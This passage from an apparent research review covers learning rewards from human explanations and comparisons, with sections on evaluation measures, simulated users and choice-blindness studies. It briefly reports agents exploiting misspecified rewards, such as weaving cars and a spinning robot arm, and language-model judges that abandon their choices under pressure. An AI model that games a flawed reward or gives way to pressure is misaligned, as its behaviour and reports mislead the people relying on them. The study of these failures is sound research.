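1. It finds the best policies under the reward in the world as the person imagines it.
2. States that none of these policies visit become candidates to avoid, and states that all of them visit become candidates to reach.
3. It searches for a policy in the real world that respects both lists.
4. If no such policy exists, it asks about the states that stand in the way ("do I need to avoid s?"), updates the lists and tries again.

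If the car's state recorded recent lane changes, the car would treat states with several of them as ones it might need to avoid. It would stay in its lane where it could and ask only if, for example, roadworks forced it to weave. Inverse reward design may instead treat the missing penalty for weaving as evidence that the designer doesn't mind it.

The algorithm solves these steps with linear programs. As printed, the last program requires the agent to visit each goal state at least zero times, which every policy does. It would need a small positive minimum to enforce the visits.

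On grids of 9 to 144 squares, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. A version of inverse reward design violated at least one expectation on average in almost every setting, but this version omitted the method's usual inference about the true reward, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. A program answered all the questions correctly, and the algorithm was given the person's exact beliefs about the environment. It would have to estimate those beliefs for a real designer.

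Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no single reward works in both the imagined and the real world. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the person confuses the two. Any reward that makes the agent press the switch the person believes is safe leads it to the unsafe state.

This result depends on rewarding the choice of switch. In the paper's formulation, rewards are given for actions, and the agent can't act after reaching either end state. If the designer could reward the agent for reaching the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there.

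The person in this example would find no fault with their reward if the agent asked which feature is wrong, and they might name the wrong switch if it asked for a reason. Asking what outcome they expect would get a useful answer. The agent could also tell them where each switch leads, so that they could correct their own belief.

### Whether language models can be trusted with the list

FLEX's results support using language models to supply missing features, but individual edits were less reliable than one would expect from its average rewards. In separate tests on the grid, GPT-4o made the wrong edit in 8.6 percent of trials when adding, 5.7 percent when generalizing and 3.8 percent when masking. If such errors were independent, a correction would get through all three steps without an error 83 percent of the time, and five corrections in a row would do so 39 percent of the time. Later corrections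 can repair some errors if the person notices them.

The learner must also choose how far to generalize. "Don't spill on my laptop" could apply to electronics, expensive things or everything on the desk. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method that infers the intent behind demonstrations and uses it to apply a learned reward to new objects. On more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the method did better than ones based on similar appearance or wording. But the inferred intent was sometimes too broad or too narrow, and the method had no way to avoid generalizing when uncertain.

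Newer language models than GPT-4o may make fewer of these mistakes. Unusual preferences are a harder problem because common sense is misleading about them. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and the relevance filter that Merker and colleagues use has a similar weakness. The robot arm tests of FLEX involved keeping coffee away from electronics, a candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass, which most people would want. A stricter test would give half the participants an unusual preference, such as keeping the coffee away from the wooden bowl but not the laptop, and count how many corrections each group needed.

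## Simulated users, real people and measures of success

Counting corrections favors a method that needs few of them, even if each one takes a long time to give. Other measures also leave things out, so which of two methods looks better can depend on which measure the researchers chose.

### What each measure can miss

The most common measure is the true reward that an agent earns after training on the learned reward. It covers everything the experimenters built into the task, but a high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. On one walking task, an agent that received zero reward for everything scored 100.7, while one trained on the true reward scored 109.9. Half the recordings came from an expert, so an agent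 that stayed close to them walked well whatever its reward. On a hopping task with poorer recordings, the scores were 28.0 and 87.5, so a high score there is much better evidence that the learned reward is right.

*Regret* is the true reward of the best available behavior minus that of the behavior the learned reward selects. If driving steadily earns a true reward of 1.0 and the car instead weaves, earning 0.4, the regret is 0.6. Hwang and colleagues used a similar measure when they tested Masked IRL on a real robot arm. Regret measures how much the behavior could still improve, but only in the situations tested. If the learned reward gives no weight to lane changes, the car still has no regret on an empty road, because weaving gains it nothing there.

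Researchers can measure accuracy on held-out comparisons (ones not used in training) with real people, because it doesn't require a known true reward. But accuracy can stay high when the reward is badly wrong, as with the spinning robot arm of Tien and colleagues. It also falls only slightly when the training data is bad. Wu trained reward models for chatbot answers after reversing some of the human choices in the training data. Reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16 percent halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. With half the choices reversed, the model's picks from up to 64 answers were no better than random ones, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

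Measuring accuracy after a shift in the data is a harder test. Hwang and colleagues swapped the colors of the cubes, which showed whether a reward depended on color or size. This kind of test only detects reliance on coincidences that researchers think to break, and it still doesn't show what an agent would do to maximize the reward.

A count of the unwanted behavior, such as lane changes per drive, is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure whether the car gets anywhere, so a parked car would have a perfect score.

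Users can also choose between the resulting behaviors. Only this measure reflects preferences the experimenters didn't anticipate. However, people can judge only the situations they see, so they may miss a fault that appears once in a thousand drives.

### Fewer marks, more minutes

Different measures of human effort can also favor different methods. Suppose one passenger corrects the car with 60 plain marks that take 10 seconds each, and another uses 20 marks with explanations that take 40 seconds each. Explanations cut the number of marks by two thirds but raise the marking time from 10 minutes to just over 13. If each passenger also has to watch a 40-second drive to find each fault, explanations reduce the total time from 50 minutes to about 27.

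The number of signals also depends on what counts as one. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rate single trajectories instead of comparing pairs. The paper points out that each comparison involves two trajectories, so a person making comparisons has to assess twice as many trajectories as a person giving the same number of ratings.

Many studies add a workload questionnaire because the time a task takes doesn't show how tiring it is. Eight people in the rating study gave an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests that they found rating easy, but they didn't try comparisons, so the score can't show that rating is easier than comparing. Workload ratings also don't measure whether the effort produced a better reward.

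### Who gave the feedback

The table covers the main tests of the methods described so far. It counts only people who gave feedback to a learner.

| Study | Source of feedback | People | Main measure | Arm without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITERS | Program | 0 | True reward; lane changes on the highway | No |
| EXPAND | Program and students | 3 | Game score | Yes |
| Basu and colleagues' feature questions | Program and students | 10 | Users' choice between drives | Yes |
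| Peng and colleagues' feature preferences | Program and people | 36 | Probability given to the best option | Yes |
| PREDILECT | Program and people | 40 | Reward in the task | Yes |
| ReCouPLe | Program | 0 | Accuracy after a shift | Yes |
| REVEALE | Program | 0 | True reward in new situations | Yes |
| ASQ | Program and people | 12 | True reward of top-ranked trajectories | Yes |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | Program and people | 12 | True reward of top-ranked trajectories | Yes |
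| FLEX | Program and people | 12 | True reward; users' ratings | No |
| PBRR | Program | 0 | True reward | Every arm |
| Tien and colleagues' comparisons | Program | 0 | Success at the task | Every arm |

Seven of these studies involved a total of 125 people. Only the EXPAND test with three students gave equal time to teaching with and without explanations, and only Basu and colleagues had people choose between behaviors learned from their own preferences. In most of the others, the researchers told participants what to want. This let the researchers calculate a true reward, but participants didn't face the difficulty of working out what they themselves wanted.

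Studies in this field commonly have few human participants or none. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a survey of preference-learning studies that excludes work on language models. Researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves, with as few as four participants.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates six kinds of feedback because this allows larger experiments that others can repeat exactly. A simulated user can also answer the thousands of comparisons that PBRR needs.

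### Answers from the learner's own formula

The difficulty is that the program's answers often come from the same formula the learner uses to interpret them. In a typical test, researchers choose some true weights and use the Bradley-Terry formula to generate choices from them. The learner then uses the same formula to search for the weights that make those choices most probable. If the questions are varied enough, it will eventually find the true weights, because the researchers generated the choices in the way the learner assumes.

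*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a test with 50 synthetic participants. Each has a set of true preferences, makes noisy choices according to the model that the learner assumes, and can add feedback in words. The researchers also ran experiments with people. Such simulations can reveal programming errors and show how much data a method would need if people fit the model, but they provide no evidence that people do fit it.

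People may not fit the usual model, which adds up the reward within each trajectory and ignores what comes after it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two short trajectories that have the same total reward, although most people would probably prefer one of them. The paper considers a model in which people prefer the trajectory with less regret, the one that departs less from the best possible course of action.

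Suppose two five-step highway drives start behind the same truck. One stays there and earns 1.0. The other changes lanes once and gains just enough speed to offset the penalty, so it also earns 1.0, but it ends with an open road ahead, which is worth another 0.6 over the rest of the trip. The usual formula counts only the five steps, so it predicts an even split between the drives. At β = 5, a passenger who takes the open road into account chooses the second drive 95 percent of the time. A learner that counts only the five steps would infer that the passenger likes speed more, or dislikes lane changes less, than they really do. Testing with a simulated user who also judges only the five steps would never reveal this error.

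*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model described real people's choices better than the usual model and led to better learned rewards. In studies of homes and movies, Morris and colleagues found that only 40 percent of participants combined all the attributes with graded weights, as the usual model assumes. The rest used shortcuts, such as basing their choice on a single attribute.

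Researchers can make simulated users less perfect. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five standard imperfections from an earlier benchmark: answering with random noise, giving too much weight to the end of a clip, pressing the wrong button, skipping questions and calling close options equal. But each answer still starts from a score the program calculated correctly, and none of the imperfections makes a user forget the laptop or give a plausible but wrong reason.

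A better test would generate answers from a model that the learner doesn't assume. For example, simulated passengers could decide by regret or by one feature at a time, while the learner kept using the Bradley-Terry formula. If explanations still helped, the result would depend less on that formula being right, although it would still depend on the researchers imagining the right kinds of error.

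### How often people and programs disagree

Recent studies have checked simulated answers against real ones, with mixed results. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), an annotator compared 1,000 pairs of drone flights. Excluding ties, the annotator's choices matched a handwritten reward 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the reward's failure to capture what makes a maneuver look good. A drone trained on the human choices performed a loop both in simulation and in reality, so those choices contained useful information. Having the annotator judge some pairs twice would help show how much of the disagreement came from the annotator's own inconsistency.

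*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar gap in a study with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The interface displayed each clip's total true reward above it to help with close cases, which probably made the volunteers agree with the true reward more often than they would have otherwise.

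*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared people's ratings with benchmark scores for 257 clips from 21 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two differed by about 0.23 on average. Agreement was highest on simple tasks where success is easy to see, and lower on tasks that depend on quantities such as velocity, which people find hard to judge by eye. In two humanoid tasks, the benchmark rewarded upright, forward movement that raters didn't consider walking or crawling. A passenger watching the weaving car might also misjudge its speed, since a difference of 3 meters per second is much harder to see than a lane change.

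The rating study is more encouraging. Agents trained on its participants' ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones, even though participants used between 4 and 12 rating levels and often rated trajectories with similar true rewards differently. The tasks, reaching a target and hopping forward, have obvious goals, so the result may not extend to people with unusual wishes.

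Real answers can also change which method looks best. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several programs that choose informative questions. With error-free simulated answers, the new method matched or beat the alternatives in most of 12 tasks. With crowdsourced answers from real people, none of the programs did better than picking questions at random. The researchers suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which the programs treated as one person's. This weakens the case for replacing reasons with well-chosen comparisons when feedback comes from a crowd, though mixed preferences would not be a problem with a single passenger.

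Language models could stand in for people without relying on the learner's formula, but they have other weaknesses. Wu had fifteen models compare chatbot answers and then challenged their choices. Nine almost never accepted a calm misstatement of what they had chosen, but a typical model changed its choice 91 percent of the time when pressed to do so. These models were weaker than the best of late 2026, so newer ones may resist better.

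### Stockings, faces and photographs

If real people supply the explanations, the reasons they give have to be at least roughly right. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known argument that they often aren't, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

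In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, for which the related answer was Tide. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the related answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never gave the word pair as the reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause them. An experiment supports this. People read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as the applicant's grades and whether she had spilled coffee. The readers reported accurately how the details affected their judgment of her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and actual effects, but the correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people who had only heard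 short descriptions of the details guessed the effects about as accurately as the readers did.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. A reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that the researchers' review of earlier research was selective and that their own results could reflect participants' ideas about what the experimenters expected.

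Morris and colleagues' results are a more direct challenge. Their participants were more accurate than observers of the same choices, by 0.17 in average correlation for homes and 0.25 for movies. The participants' correlation for homes was at least 0.80, while 147 decision scientists predicted 0.44 on average. But the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and passengers don't normally do that.

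*Choice blindness* experiments test whether people notice when someone switches the outcome of their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of face photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13 percent of these trials, and in at most 26 percent when later reports were included. Their reasons for choosing faces they had actually rejected were as detailed, emotional and confident as their other reasons. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

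The thesis *Choice Blindness* (2006) reports similar experiments with jam and tea, in which shoppers noticed at most a third of the switches. The 50 people in Wu's study of chatbot answers noticed an even smaller share.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice when their choice is switched but say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which in 8 of 30 trials showed them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Participants objected aloud in 56 percent of those trials. After the researchers explained what had happened, participants identified 84 percent of the switched trials and wrongly picked about 3 percent of the others. Their pupils also widened after switches they had not objected to. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the switches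 were part of the experiment.

This is good evidence that people often know what they chose. It is weaker evidence that their feedback is reliable, because eight of those ten still said they had made up reasons for the wrong photograph. Wu points out that a learner receives the same misleading data whether the person failed to notice or kept quiet.

Naming a visible feature of a drive should be easier than most of these tasks. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when a cause is noticeable and plausible, and four lane changes in five steps are both. A passenger is less likely to notice being influenced by which video appeared on the right or came last, and might cite speed or lane changes instead. Designers can reduce this risk by randomizing the order and position of the videos, and by keeping both on the screen with the chosen one marked.

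Unusual preferences are a greater concern. If people only report plausible causes, a passenger who dislikes the left lane for a private reason may still say that the car was too fast. And if a stranger could have guessed the stated reason, asking the passenger adds little. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, however, participants had an advantage over observers, which suggests that people know more than a stranger could guess.

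### Whether people can tell that a correction worked

A person who gives good reasons for their corrections still has to decide when to stop correcting an agent. Solomon and colleagues studied this decision in October 2025 with an agent that collected colored balls. The agent scored 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one and −3 for entering lava, and lost 0.1 with each step.

After each of five rounds of corrections, the program proposed one of six ready-made policies, which put different weights on these events. One group of 69 people had to accept every change. The other three groups first saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected (62 people), on a random board (76) or on the board where the policies' scores differed most (73).

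Corrections often made the agent worse. In the group that had to accept every change, the new policy was better on the corrected board 74 percent of the time, but better on average across 18 boards only 65 percent of the time.

People who rewatched the corrected board judged it most accurately. When a change helped overall, they were right about that board 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for people who saw the board with the largest difference. But they usually missed changes that did harm overall, which people who saw the board with the largest difference usually noticed. People who saw the largest difference also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 across the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for people who saw random boards and 8.11 for people who had no choice.

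Participants' satisfaction didn't reflect these differences. The three groups that saw demonstrations rated them between 4.6 and 5.0 out of 7 overall, with no significant difference.

At the end, participants could play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. In the group that had seen the largest differences, people who trusted the agent had better agents than people who didn't. This was not true in the other groups.

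A passenger's task would be harder in one respect. The researchers told participants exactly how many points everything was worth and checked that they understood, but a passenger who isn't sure how much they mind weaving can't calculate whether a change helped. The findings also matter for ITERS because it stops when the user is satisfied, and a passenger who always watches the car in the same kind of traffic may approve a correction that makes it drive worse elsewhere.

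### A decisive trial

The equal-time experiment proposed earlier would be more decisive with a few changes. Each participant would teach their own preferences to two simulated cars, on different days and in random order. They would explain their choices for only one car, and half of them would answer the unrelated questions while teaching the other. The 30 minutes for each car would include everything they do, from watching drives to typing reasons.

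All the teaching would take place on busy roads. Participants would then choose between their two cars on new roads. Some of the drives would come from a random sample of traffic, to show how the cars usually behave. Others would come from situations where the cars behave most differently, because people in the study by Solomon and colleagues were best at judging harmful changes in such situations. The researchers would also record speed, crashes, lane changes and workload.

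A weaker preference takes more participants to detect. If 60 percent of people truly preferred the car taught with explanations, each half of the trial would need about 194 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If 74 percent did, as in the choices that Basu and colleagues recorded, 32 would be enough.

Researchers could test the effect of wrong explanations without taking more of participants' time. The program would replace one explanation in ten, or one in five, with another feature that also differed between the two drives, and train additional cars on the altered data. In the earlier example of a passenger who cares about distance and one who cares about the right lane, a wrong answer cancels a right one, so five explanations with one error provide only as much evidence as three correct ones. Random errors may be too mild a test, since people's real mistakes probably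 lean toward whatever sounds plausible. Another version would therefore use the reason that most other participants gave for similar choices as the replacement.

Finally, observers would watch each participant's drives and choices and guess the reasons for those choices, and the program would train another car on their guesses. If participants liked that car as much as the one trained on their own explanations, designers could get the reasons from someone else, and passengers would only need to choose between drives.
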